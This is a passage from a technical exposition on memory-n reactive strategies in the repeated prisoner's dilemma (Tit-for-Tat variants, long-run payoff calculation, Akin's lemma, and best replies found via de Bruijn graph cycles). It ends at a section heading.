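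In these names, the "tats" are the consecutive defections that trigger a punishment, and the "tits" are the punishing defections that follow. A rule with k tits for m tats defects if the co-player's last m + k − 1 moves include m defections in a row, so it is a reactive strategy with memory m + k − 1. TF2T has k = 1 and m = 2, 2TFT has k = 2 and m = 1, and 2TF2T has k = m = 2.

### The strategies as small machines

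Each of these rules can also be written as a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the co-player's move in that round determines the next state. Fudenberg and colleagues draw TFT, TF2T, 2TFT and 2TF2T this way in their appendix. TFT needs two states, and TF2T and 2TFT need three. Every machine starts in state 1.

| Strategy | State | Player's move | Next state if co-player plays C | Next state if co-player plays D |
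|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| TF2T | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| | 3 | D | 1 | 3 |
| 2TFT | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 3 | 2 |
| | 3 | D | 1 | 2 |

The three states of TF2T correspond to a current run of zero, one, or at least two defections by the co-player. The states of 2TFT correspond to how many times the co-player has cooperated since last defecting, which is at least twice in state 1, not at all in state 2, and once in state 3. The states also show the mirror symmetry, since TF2T has two cooperative states and one defecting state, and 2TFT has the reverse.

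A machine can have fewer states than there are histories because it merges histories that call for the same behaviour now and later. TF2T merges CC with DC, because in both cases the co-player would have to defect twice more to provoke a punishment. 2TFT merges CD with DD. Delayed TFT needs all four states, because the older move determines the current response and the newer move determines the next one.

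TFnT and nTFT each need only n + 1 states, so with ten rounds of memory they need 11 states for 1,024 histories. Unlike most counting strategies, they let the player keep a single running count instead of remembering the order of the last n moves. 2TF2T needs four states for its eight histories.

Gaffney and colleagues define a strategy's memory depth as the smallest number of recent rounds, including the player's own moves, that is always enough to determine the next move. TFT has a memory depth of one and TF2T a memory depth of two, however one draws the machine. The number of states depends on the notation and does not measure how far back a strategy looks. Gaffney and colleagues attach the player's moves to the transitions between states. In that notation, TFT usually has one state, while TF2T and 2TFT have two.

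Even a two-state machine can have infinite memory depth. In one example from Gaffney and colleagues, the machine always cooperates in state 1, copies the co-player's latest move in state 2, and switches state whenever the co-player cooperates. After a long stretch of mutual cooperation, an observer can't tell from the recent moves which state the machine is in, and so can't predict how it will respond to a defection. Gaffney and colleagues calculated the memory depth of 17 finite-state strategies in the Axelrod library, an open-source Python collection. Thirteen had infinite depth, including all four with only two states.

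The machine that Gaffney and colleagues describe for Fortress-3 does not match their table. The machine cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row, whereas in the table Fortress-3 cooperates only after three defections. The machine responds exactly as 3TFT does.

### Leniency and forgiveness

TF2T and 2TFT change different qualities of TFT, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency and forgiveness. Leniency means not punishing the first defection, and forgiveness means being willing to return to cooperation after a punishment. The researchers added several lenient strategies to their analysis after reading participants' accounts of how they had played. Many had given the other player the benefit of the doubt after one defection, because in most versions of the experiment the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice.

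| Strategy | Defections in a row that trigger punishment | Rounds of punishment if the co-player then cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 1 |
| TF2T | 2 | 1 |
| TF3T | 3 | 1 |
| 2TFT | 1 | 2 |
| 2TF2T | 2 | 2 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | No end |
| Lenient Grim 2 | 2 | No end |

TFT is forgiving but not lenient. Lenient Grim 2 is the opposite, because it waits for two consecutive rounds in which either player defected and then defects forever. TF2T is both lenient and forgiving. 2TFT is not lenient, and it forgives more slowly than TFT. A pure strategy needs more than one round of memory to be lenient, because the player has to distinguish a first defection from a second.

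In the experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency by how often players cooperated in the round immediately after their partner's first defection. Delayed TFT would count as lenient by that measure, although it punishes every isolated defection two rounds after it occurs. A pure reactive-2 strategy leaves an isolated defection unpunished only if it cooperates after both CD and DC. Fudenberg and colleagues measured forgiveness by how often players returned to cooperation after defecting in the previous round, counting only players who had begun by cooperating and had met a defection while cooperating.

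Other authors define forgiveness differently. Wolfe and Plotkin's "forgiveness", the chance of cooperating right after a defection, is closer to what Fudenberg and colleagues measure as leniency. A GTFT player, for example, leaves many first defections unpunished. Axelrod (2001), in *Tit-for-tat Strategies*, uses "generosity" for occasionally cooperating after a defection and "contrition" for cooperating after being punished. A contrite player must remember their own defection to recognise the punishment as deserved, so contrition is outside the reactive family.

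### Where the names come from, and where they mislead

"Tit for tat", a variant of "tip for tap", is an old English expression for returning a blow with a blow. Anatol Rapoport entered Tit-for-Tat in Axelrod's first computer tournament, around 1980. Glynatsi and colleagues cite Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 paper for Tit-for-Two-Tat.

Fudenberg and colleagues write 2TFT out as "2-Tits-for-1-Tat". They included it because one round of punishment was enough to sustain cooperation in only one of the four payoff settings they tested. They also added a version of Win-Stay Lose-Shift with two rounds of punishment. Glynatsi and colleagues use the name "Two-Tit-for-Tat" for the same responses, (1, 0, 0, 0).

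"Two tits for a tat" could also describe a player who defects exactly twice and then cooperates again, whatever the co-player has done in the meantime. Fudenberg and colleagues call this strategy T2 and take it from earlier work by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. They explain that 2TFT, by contrast, returns to cooperation only if the co-player cooperated in both punishment rounds. T2 also starts a punishment after a defection by either player, whereas 2TFT responds only to the co-player's defections.

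In the nine-round example, T2 defects in rounds 4, 5, 7 and 8. It cooperates in round 6, when 2TFT is still defecting because of the co-player's defection in round 5. T2 isn't a reactive strategy for any n, because it cooperates in every third round against a constant defector, even though the co-player's history is always an unbroken run of defections.

*Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2021) also uses the name "extended tit-for-tat" for a strategy that is outside the family because it depends on both players' last two moves. If the co-player cooperated in the last two rounds, this strategy cooperates when the player also cooperated in both and defects when the player defected in both.

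Some published names come without a clear definition. The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists "Hard tit for tat" and "Hard tit for 2 tats" among the entrants in a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. The library's developers had to guess the rules of many entrants from their names and the classical definitions. Printing a strategy's list beside its name can prevent this confusion. In their preprint, Glynatsi and colleagues mistakenly call TF2T "Tit-for-Tat", but the list beside the name, (1, 1, 1, 0), identifies the strategy as TF2T.

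## How long-run payoffs are calculated

When both players have finite memories, their recent moves determine the probability of each outcome in the next round. The repeated game is then a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A player's average payoff can be calculated from the share of rounds the game spends in each state.

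### Two players who remember one round

With one round of memory, the states are the four possible outcomes of the last round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's move first. Suppose player 1 uses the reactive-1 strategy (0.9, 0.3) and player 2 uses (0.8, 0.2). After CD, player 1 has just seen a defection and cooperates with probability 0.3, while player 2 has just seen cooperation and cooperates with probability 0.8. They choose independently, so the next outcome is CC with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The same multiplication gives every entry of the transition matrix:

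| Last outcome | Next CC | Next CD | Next DC | Next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CD | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| DC | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| DD | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

If both players cooperate in round one, the first row of the matrix M gives the probabilities for round two. Multiplying those by M gives the probabilities for round three, when the chance of mutual cooperation is 0.577. By round eleven, each player's chance of cooperating is within 0.003 of its final value. The probabilities settle at a list v that another round leaves unchanged, so v = vM. In this list, the probability is about 0.390 for CC, 0.267 for CD, 0.204 for DC and 0.140 for DD. Player 1's average payoff is therefore 2 × 0.390 − 1 × 0.267 + 3 × 0.204 + 0 × 0.140, or about 1.125. Player 2 averages about 1.38.

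Baek and colleagues use the same four states but add c to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, which raises every average payoff by c.

If all the responses lie strictly between 0 and 1, as they do here, v is unique. With pure strategies, v = vM can have several solutions, and the opening moves determine which one applies. When two TFT players open differently, the round-by-round probabilities never converge, but their averages over many rounds converge to one half each for CD and DC. Glynatsi and colleagues, in their preprint, and Lesigang and colleagues both write that the round-by-round probabilities always converge. This is slightly too strong, but it doesn't affect their payoff results, which need only the averages.

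### Longer memories

When players remember n rounds, a state is a joint n-history, which lists both players' last n moves. Each new round drops the oldest outcome from the list and adds the latest. For example, if n = 2 and the last two outcomes were CD and then DC, the next state consists of DC followed by whichever of the four outcomes occurs next.

Every state therefore has at most four successors, however long the memory. The number of states grows much faster:

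| Rounds remembered | Rows in the matrix | Entries | Entries that can be above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 4,096 | 256 |

The matrix for n rounds has 4ⁿ rows and 4ⁿ columns. Balabanova and colleagues show how to build it from the matrix for n − 1 rounds. Only entries along four diagonals can be non-zero.

The calculation then proceeds as before, except that each state now contains n rounds, so we have to choose which rounds to take the payoff from. Glynatsi and colleagues use the latest round, and Balabanova and colleagues average over all n. Both methods give the same long-run payoff, because each round passes through every position in the n-round window in turn.

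For two memory-1 players, a formula from William Press and Freeman Dyson gives each player's long-run payoff without requiring v. Balabanova and colleagues use it for their simplest case. The formula divides one 4 × 4 determinant by another. The two differ only in their last column, which contains the player's four payoffs in the first and four ones in the second.

### When one player ignores the other

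The calculation is much smaller when a reactive-n player meets a self-reactive-n player. Both respond only to the self-reactive player's last n moves, so the state only needs to record those moves. This reduces the number of states from 4ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 64 to 8 when n = 3.

For n = 1, let the self-reactive player cooperate with probability u after their own C and w after their own D. The matrix is:

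| Self-reactive player's last move | Next C | Next D |
|---|---|---|
| C | u | 1 − u |
| D | w | 1 − w |

If x is this player's long-run rate of cooperation, then x = ux + w(1 − x), which gives x = w/(1 − u + w). The formula fails only when u = 1 and w = 0, because the player then repeats the opening move forever. For an alternator, u = 0 and w = 1, so x = 1/2.

If u = 0.6 and w = 0.3, the self-reactive player cooperates in x = 3/7 ≈ 0.429 of rounds. A reactive co-player using (0.8, 0.2) cooperates in 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 × 4/7 ≈ 0.457 of rounds. The self-reactive player's average payoff is 3 × 0.457 − 0.429 ≈ 0.943, and the reactive player's is about 0.829.

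Other prisoner's dilemmas also require the share of rounds ending in each joint outcome. After the self-reactive player's C, both players cooperate with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and after a D, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Weighting these by 3/7 and 4/7 gives mutual cooperation in 24% of rounds. Multiplying the two players' overall cooperation rates would give only 19.6%, because it ignores that both players respond to the same move. Glynatsi and colleagues' payoff formula applies this weighting to all four outcomes. They use the smaller matrix to search for best replies to reactive strategies.

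### A formula for two reactive-1 players

Two reactive-1 players do respond to each other, but their payoffs still have a simple formula. Let player 1 use (p₁, q₁) and player 2 use (p₂, q₂), and let r₁ = p₁ − q₁ and r₂ = p₂ − q₂ be their degrees of reciprocity. Call their long-run rates of cooperation x₁ and x₂. Player 1 sees cooperation in a share x₂ of rounds and defection in the rest, so

x₁ = p₁x₂ + q₁(1 − x₂) = q₁ + r₁x₂.

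In the same way, x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives x₁ = q₁ + r₁q₂ + r₁r₂x₁, and therefore

x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁)/(1 − r₁r₂).

In the donation game, player 1's payoff is bx₂ − cx₁ and player 2's is bx₁ − cx₂.

For (0.9, 0.3) against (0.8, 0.2), both degrees of reciprocity are 0.6 and the denominator is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Player 1 cooperates in 0.42/0.64 = 0.656 of rounds and player 2 in 0.38/0.64 = 0.594. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 1.125 for player 1 and 1.375 for player 2. The four-state matrix gives the same result but takes much more work. The formula fails only if both players use TFT or both use anti-tit-for-tat, which makes the denominator 0.

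Wolfe and Plotkin use the relation x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁ to interpret the formula. Each additional unit of cooperation by player 1 lowers player 1's payoff by c and raises it by br₂ through player 2's response. Player 1's payoff is therefore bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁, which in the example is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.656 = 1.125.

The two cooperation rates are also enough to calculate payoffs in other prisoner's dilemmas, because the moves of two reactive-1 players in the same round are independent in the long run. Player 1's move depends on player 2's previous move, and player 2's depends on player 1's. If the previous moves were independent, the new ones are too. The share of mutual cooperation is therefore x₁x₂ = 0.656 × 0.594 = 0.390, as before. Balabanova and colleagues use such products. Their formula for the second player's rate has a misprint, with the first player's degree of reciprocity in the numerator,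 but their final formula for the donation game is correct.

### Why the formula fails with longer memories

The co-player's overall cooperation rate is the only thing about the co-player that affects how often a reactive-1 player cooperates. Lesigang and colleagues prove that in any additive game, replacing a reactive-1 player's co-player with someone who chooses moves at random, with the same overall frequencies, changes neither player's payoff.

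With two or more rounds of memory, the order of the co-player's moves matters as well. TF2T's rate of cooperation, for instance, can vary widely even among co-players who all cooperate half the time:

| Co-player's moves | Share of rounds after DD | TF2T's rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, repeated | 0 | 1 |
| A coin toss every round | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C, C, D, D, repeated | 0.25 | 0.75 |
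| 100 rounds of C, 100 of D, repeated | 0.495 | 0.505 |

If both players are reactive, the order of each player's moves depends on the order of the other's. Suppose TFT meets the reactive-2 strategy (0, 1, 1, 0), which cooperates when the co-player's last two moves were different. If TFT opens with C and the reactive-2 player acts as though TFT had cooperated in the two rounds before the game, play soon settles into a cycle of seven rounds. The reactive-2 player repeats C, C, C, D, D, C, D, and TFT repeats the same moves one round later. Each player cooperates in 4/7 of rounds and averages a payoff of 8/7 (about 1.14).

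We could not have predicted this from the overall cooperation rates alone. If TFT's successive moves were independent and TFT cooperated at rate x, its last two moves would differ with probability 2x(1 − x). Setting this equal to x gives x = 1/2 and a payoff of 1 for each player. In general, finding the payoffs of two reactive-n players requires the matrix with 4ⁿ rows.

### Akin's lemma

The methods so far require both strategies. A result by Ethan Akin requires only one of them, and it holds whatever the co-player does, provided that the long-run averages exist. It gives two ways of calculating the same player's rate of cooperation. The proof by Lesigang and colleagues takes four steps for a memory-1 player:

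1. Let ρ(t) be the probability that the player cooperates in round t. Add up the changes from each round to the next over τ rounds. All the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves ρ(τ + 1) − ρ(1).
2. This difference is between −1 and 1. Divided by τ, it goes to 0 as τ grows, so the average change per round is 0.
3. The strategy also determines each change. The probability ρ(t + 1) is the average of the player's four responses, weighted by the chances of the four outcomes in round t. The probability ρ(t) is the total chance of the two outcomes in which the player cooperated.
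4. Since the average change is 0, these two quantities must have the same long-run average.

If m stands for the player's responses and v for the long-run shares of the outcomes, with the player's own move first, then

v(CC)m(CC) + v(CD)m(CD) + v(DC)m(DC) + v(DD)m(DD) = v(CC) + v(CD).

In the earlier example, player 1 cooperates with probability 0.9 after the opponent cooperates, which happens in 0.594 of rounds, and with probability 0.3 after the opponent defects, which happens in 0.406. The left side is 0.9 × 0.594 + 0.3 × 0.406 = 0.656, which is player 1's cooperation rate.

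The version for n rounds replaces the four outcomes with joint n-histories. Ueda extended the lemma to longer memories by comparing the player's responses with the player's own last move. Glynatsi and colleagues allow a comparison with the player's move k rounds ago, for any k from 1 to n. The average response equals the share of n-histories in which the player cooperated k rounds ago. Both equal the player's overall cooperation rate, because shifting the count by a few rounds does not change an average over infinitely many rounds.

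### Why Tit-for-Tat equalises payoffs

TFT's response is 1 if the co-player cooperated last round and 0 otherwise, so its average response is the co-player's rate of cooperation. By Akin's lemma, the average response is also TFT's own rate of cooperation, so the two rates are equal. Delayed TFT responds in the same way to the co-player's move from k rounds ago. Counting moves from k rounds ago instead of last round doesn't change the co-player's rate of cooperation, so the argument works for every delay.

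Equal rates of cooperation imply equal payoffs in every prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn the same after CC and after DD. They earn different amounts only when one of them defects alone, and then the defector gets T − S more than the cooperator. Player 1 cooperates alone in a share v(CD) of rounds and defects alone in a share v(DC). The difference between these shares is also the difference between the two players' rates of cooperation, so

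player 1's payoff − player 2's payoff = (T − S)(x₂ − x₁).

In the running example, T − S is 4. Player 1, with (0.9, 0.3), has a cooperation rate 0.0625 higher than player 2, with (0.8, 0.2), and so earns 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 less per round. If either player uses TFT or any delayed version of it, both players cooperate at the same rate and earn the same payoff, whatever strategy the co-player uses.

The two players' long-run average payoffs are equal, but their totals can differ over a finite stretch of the game. After any round, a TFT player who opens with C has cooperated either as often as the co-player or once more, so the co-player leads by either 0 or 4 points. If the player instead copies moves with a delay of k rounds and opens with k cooperative moves, the lead can reach 4k. These early losses still count when payoffs are discounted, as in TFT's game against ALLD.

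TFT and GTFT belong to a larger class called zero-determinant strategies, which let a player enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. TFT ties the co-player's payoff to the TFT player's own, while GTFT fixes it at b − c. In the running example, a GTFT player whose co-player cooperates at rate x cooperates at rate 2/3 + x/3, so the co-player earns 3(2/3 + x/3) − x = 2, whatever x is. Glynatsi and colleagues show that delayed versions of GTFT fix the co-player's payoff at the same level.

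Copying does not equalise payoffs in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, a co-player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors beats a copier in every round, because each move beats the previous one, which the copier is playing. Both players use each move a third of the time, but a game with three moves has more than one kind of unequal outcome, and equal frequencies don't ensure that each occurs as often as its reverse. In an additive game with three or more moves, equal frequencies still equalise payoffs, since payoffs depend only on those frequencies.

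### Payoffs against an alternator

An alternator's last two moves are CD in half of all rounds and DC in the other half. A reactive-2 player therefore cooperates at a rate of (p(CD) + p(DC))/2. Over two rounds, as Glynatsi and colleagues explain, the alternator pays c once and receives b with probability p(CD) in one round and p(DC) in the other. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs per round are:

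| Strategy | Rate of cooperation | Strategy's payoff | Alternator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed TFT | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| TF2T | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GTFT | 0.833 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 2TFT | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| ALLD | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

TF2T behaves like ALLC because its opponent never defects twice in a row, and 2TFT behaves like ALLD after the opening because its opponent never cooperates twice in a row.

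TFT and delayed TFT earn the same average payoff against the alternator here. TFT always makes the opposite move to the alternator, so the players take turns earning 3 and −1. Delayed TFT copies the alternator's move from two rounds ago, which is the same as its current move, so both players earn 2 in one round and 0 in the next. The averages are equal because the donation game is additive. With the payoffs Axelrod used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), both players would average 2.5 when the strategy is TFT but only 2 when it is delayed TFT.

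### A test for never being outscored

*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) calls a strategy unbeatable if it always earns at least as much as the opponent. The gap formula implies that a strategy is never outscored in the long run if, against every possible opponent, it cooperates no more often than the opponent does.

To check how a reactive-n strategy does in the long run, it is enough to look at a short list of repeating sequences of the co-player's moves. Those moves trace a path through the 2ⁿ possible histories. Each time the path returns to an earlier history, it completes a loop, which we can remove before following the path further. All but a handful of the moves therefore belong to loops that contain no history twice, and each of these loops corresponds to a short repeating sequence. If the strategy cooperates no more often than the co-player in every such loop, the same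 is true over the whole game.

For n = 2 there are six loops, which correspond to repeating C, D, CD, CCD, CDD or CCDD. The sequence D requires p(DD) = 0, because the co-player never cooperates. The sequence CD contains one cooperative move and produces the histories CD and DC once each, so it requires p(CD) + p(DC) ≤ 1. The other four conditions follow from these two. In CCD, for example, the strategy is expected to cooperate p(CC) + p(CD) + p(DC) times, which is then at most 2, the number of times the co-player cooperates.

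TFT and delayed TFT pass, with p(CD) + p(DC) exactly 1. 2TFT passes with a sum of 0. TF2T fails because its sum is 2, and the alternator outscores it by 2 per round. GTFT and ALLC fail even against ALLD, since after DD GTFT sometimes cooperates and ALLC always does. Six of the 16 pure reactive-2 strategies pass: TFT, delayed TFT, 2TFT, ALLD, one that cooperates only when the co-player has just started defecting, and one that cooperates only when the co-player has just stopped.

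TFT and 2TFT also pass for a simpler reason. Both cooperate only if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, so after the opening, each of their cooperative moves follows a separate cooperative move by the co-player. The same holds for nTFT with any n. TFnT fails for every n above 1, and a co-player can exploit it more as n grows. A co-player who repeatedly defects n − 1 times and then cooperates once never triggers a punishment and outscores TFnT by 4(n − 1)/n per round. Against TF3T, this co-player averages 2.67 per round and TF3T averages 0.

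A strategy can pass the test and still earn a low payoff. ALLD passes but earns 0 against itself, less than the 2 that TF2T earns against itself despite failing. Whether a strategy can sustain cooperation depends on whether a co-player could earn more than 2 against it.

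## Why a best reply needs to track only one's own past moves

To find out whether anyone could earn more than 2 against a strategy, we need to find a best reply to it. Against a reactive-n co-player, we can limit the search to strategies that use only the player's own last n moves, because at least one of them earns as much as any strategy could.

### Extra memory gains nothing

William Press and Freeman Dyson published the underlying result in 2012, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with average payoffs. According to the summary in *Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025), a player facing a memory-n strategy can obtain any feasible payoff with some memory-n strategy. At least one best reply therefore has no more memory than the co-player's strategy.

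The co-player cannot respond to differences they don't remember. Suppose the co-player uses the reactive-1 strategy (0.8, 0.4), and the player repeats C, C, D, which requires remembering two rounds. The player follows a C with another C half the time, and always follows a D with a C. Someone who remembers only their own last move can match this on average by cooperating with probability 1/2 after a C and with certainty after a D. Their moves come in a less regular order, but they also cooperate in two thirds of rounds. Because the co-player responds only to the latest move, they cooperate in two thirds of rounds in both cases, and the player earns an average of 3 × 2/3 − 2/3 = 1.33 per round.

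### Replacing any strategy with one that ignores the co-player

Glynatsi and colleagues prove a sharper result for reactive co-players. For any strategy a player uses against a reactive-n co-player, some self-reactive-n strategy gives each player exactly the same payoff as the original, as long as the long-run averages exist.

Take a Win-Stay Lose-Shift player, who responds to both players' last moves, against the same co-player, (0.8, 0.4). The four-state matrix gives these long-run frequencies, with the player's own move first:

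| Outcome of a round | Frequency, out of 16 rounds | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 6 | C |
| CD | 3 | D |
| DC | 4 | D |
| DD | 3 | C |

The player cooperates in 9 rounds out of 16, and follows 6 of those 9 with another C. In the other 7 rounds the player defects, and follows 3 of them with a C. The replacement therefore cooperates with probability 2/3 after its own C and 3/7 after its own D. It cooperates in 9/16 of all rounds, and the co-player cooperates in 0.8 × 9/16 + 0.4 × 7/16 = 10/16, as before. With either strategy, the player earns 1.3125 per round and the co-player earns 1.0625. Each of the four outcomes is as frequent as before, so the replacement would leave both players' earnings unchanged for any payoff values.

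The general proof uses the same averaging:

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to the player's own last n moves.
2. In each group, find the share of rounds in which the player cooperates next. This share becomes the replacement's cooperation probability for that history.
3. The co-player's chance of cooperating is the same throughout a group, because it depends only on the history that defines the group. The player may have had other reasons to cooperate in some of these rounds and defect in others, but those reasons don't affect the co-player's simultaneous move.
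4. Each group therefore leads to the four outcomes in the same proportions as before. It also leads to the player's next n-histories in the same proportions, so the long-run frequencies of those histories still balance, and the payoffs are unchanged.

The replacement strategy sometimes has to randomize its opening move. Suppose a player tosses a coin once and then either always cooperates or always defects. The averaging produces the rule "repeat your last move", which matches the original payoffs only if the replacement also tosses a coin for its first move.

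The proof in the preprint includes a slightly stronger claim than this, that the frequencies of all joint n-histories stay the same. That is true for n = 1 but not in general. A TFT player's move always matches the co-player's previous move. This match appears in joint histories of two rounds, and a replacement that ignores the co-player can't reproduce it. The theorem still holds, because payoffs depend only on the player's own history and the outcome of the next round.

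### Why the reply can be pure

There are still infinitely many self-reactive strategies, but Glynatsi and colleagues reduce them to a finite list by varying one cooperation probability at a time. The player's average payoff is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in that probability. A bounded fraction of this kind always rises, always falls or stays constant as the probability increases. The player can therefore move the probability to 0 or 1 without lowering the payoff, and then do the same with the next one, until the strategy is pure.

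Against (0.8, 0.4), a self-reactive player who cooperates with probability u after its own C and w after its own D earns 1.2 + 0.2w/(1 − u + w). With u = 2/3 and w = 3/7 this is 1.3125, the same payoff that Win-Stay Lose-Shift earns. The payoff increases with u until u = 1, where the player always cooperates in the long run and earns 1.4, the most any strategy can earn against this co-player.

This gives a finite test for a Nash equilibrium. A reactive-n strategy is an equilibrium exactly when no pure self-reactive-n strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. There are 16 candidates to check for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3, the same as the number of pure reactive-n strategies. One sentence of the preprint gives the number as 2ⁿ, but the correct figures appear elsewhere in it. For a nice strategy, the payoff to beat is the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 2 in the running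 example. TF2T fails the test because one of the 16 candidates, the alternator, earns 2.5 against it.

Since the list is finite, one candidate is at least as good as all the others, so a best reply always exists. Lesigang (2025) points this out in *Best Responses in Repeated Games with Conditional Strategies* and extends the proof to games with any finite number of moves.

### Co-players who respond to a summary of the history

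An older and more general theory leads to the same conclusion. In *Should I remember more than you?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2010) study players who respond only to a summary of the history, called a "factor". A reactive-n player's summary is the other player's last n moves. The question is whether a best reply to such a player can use the same summary.

Levínský and colleagues prove that, with discounted payoffs, if an opponent's strategy depends only on a summary of past play, a player has a pure best reply based on the same summary, provided the summary is recursive. A summary is recursive if the old summary and the latest round are enough to work out the new one. A player's last n moves meet this condition, because one can drop the oldest move and add the latest. Lesigang and her co-authors credit this earlier work with the theorem that every reactive-n strategy has a pure self-reactive-n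 best reply, and Lesigang describes the proof by Glynatsi and colleagues as independent.

If the summary isn't recursive, a best reply may need more information than the co-player uses. For example, the counting strategy TF2T responds only to how many of the other player's last two moves were C. This number isn't recursive, because it can't be updated without knowing the order of the moves. The best reply to TF2T is to alternate between C and D. An alternator always has exactly one C in their last two moves, so a player who knew only this number could not tell whether to cooperate or defect next.

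With discounting, the moves that lead into a repeating pattern also matter. Against TF2T, an alternator's long-run average is 2.5 whichever move comes first, but with δ = 0.9 its normalised payoff is 2.53 if it opens with D and 2.47 if it opens with C. Lesigang notes that a search with discounting would have to combine every possible lead-in with every repeating pattern it could lead to.

Lin, Tang and colleagues show that in finitely repeated games with a known last round, the best reply to a strategy with k rounds of memory may need more than any fixed amount of memory. In a game of exactly ten rounds, for example, the best reply to TFT is to cooperate nine times and then defect. The recent moves are all C before both round nine and round ten, so the player has to know the round number.

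### A best reply as a route through a graph

Many of the 16 or 256 candidates end up making the same moves. Lesigang removes this duplication by drawing the player's possible histories as a de Bruijn graph. Each node is one of the player's own n-histories, and each arrow leads to a history that can come next.

For n = 2 the graph has four nodes and eight arrows:

- From CC, playing C returns to CC and playing D leads to CD.
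- From CD, playing C leads to DC and playing D leads to DD.
- From DC, playing C leads to CC and playing D leads to CD.
- From DD, playing C leads to DC and playing D returns to DD.

A game against a reactive-2 co-player is a walk through this graph, with a payoff at each step. The node determines the co-player's chance of cooperating, and the arrow is the player's own move, so together they determine the next round's expected payoff.

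A pure self-reactive player always leaves a given node by the same arrow, so once the player returns to a node, it repeats the same route forever. One of Lesigang's examples is a player with n = 3 who opens with C, C, D and afterwards cooperates only after CCD and CDD. The player goes from CCD to CDC, DCD, CDD and DDC, then back to DCD. From then on, the player repeats D, C, D and never returns to CCD or CDC. Two players who end up in the same cycle earn the same long-run payoff against any given reactive-n co-player, even if they reached the cycle by different routes.

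The six cycles of the n = 2 graph that visit no node twice are those listed in the test for never being outscored. Glynatsi and colleagues use the reactive-2 strategy p = (0.37, 0.89, 0.95, 0.23) in a simulation with b = 3 and c = 1. The table lists each cycle's payoff per round against p and against TF2T.

| Repeated moves | Histories visited | Strategies that end here, out of 64 | Payoff against p | Payoff against TF2T |
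|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | CC | 17 | 0.11 | 2 |
| D | DD | 17 | 0.69 | 0 |
| CD | CD, DC | 12 | 2.26 | 2.5 |
| CCD | CC, CD, DC | 7 | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| CDD | CD, DC, DD | 7 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| CCDD | CC, CD, DC, DD | 4 | 1.33 | 1.75 |

The 64 strategies are the 16 pure self-reactive-2 strategies, each with four possible pairs of opening moves. The payoff is three times the co-player's average response over the visited histories, minus the share of rounds in which the player cooperates. For CDD against p, this gives 3 × (0.89 + 0.95 + 0.23)/3 − 1/3 = 1.74.

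The graph also provides a second proof that a pure self-reactive reply is enough. We can cut any long walk into cycles of this kind, with only a few steps left over. The walk's average payoff is a weighted average of the cycles' payoffs, so it can't exceed the payoff of the best cycle. This bound also holds for players who randomise or respond to the co-player, because their own moves trace a walk through the same graph and the expected payoff of each step is unchanged.

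### Finding the best cycle

Lesigang counts 3 cycles for n = 1, 6 for n = 2 and 19 for n = 3. For each n, one cycle is steady cooperation, which earns exactly the mutual-cooperation payoff against a nice strategy and so never rules the strategy out as an equilibrium. The other cycles give 2, 5 and 18 conditions, the same as the number of inequalities Glynatsi and colleagues had derived for nice strategies in the general prisoner's dilemma.

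There are 179 cycles for n = 4 and 30,176 for n = 5. With three possible moves instead of two, there are 8, 148 and 3,382,522 cycles for n = 1, 2 and 3. Nobody has found a formula for the total, but there is one for the number of cycles that visit every history exactly once. With two moves and n = 10, there are more than 10¹⁵¹ of these alone.

We can find the best reply to a particular strategy without listing all the cycles. Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds the cycle with the highest average payoff in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of nodes times the number of arrows. For n = 10, that product is 1,024 × 2,048, or about two million.

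For each number of steps from 0 to N, where N is the number of nodes, the algorithm finds the highest total payoff of any route from a chosen starting node to each node. It builds these routes one step at a time. A route of N steps must visit some node twice, so it contains a cycle. For each end node, the algorithm takes the best total for N steps, subtracts the best total for each smaller number of steps, divides each difference by the number of extra steps, and keeps the smallest result. The largest of these results over all end nodes is the best cycle's average payoff per step.

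Against (0.8, 0.4) there are two nodes, C and D. Starting from C, one step earns 1.4 for cooperating and 2.4 for defecting. The best two-step route ending at C earns 2.8, by cooperating twice, and the best one ending at D earns 3.8, by cooperating and then defecting. For end node C, the comparisons give 2.8/2 = 1.4 and 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4. For end node D, the only comparison is 3.8 − 2.4 = 1.4. The best cycle therefore earns 1.4 per round, the same as steady cooperation.

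### One move less in the donation game

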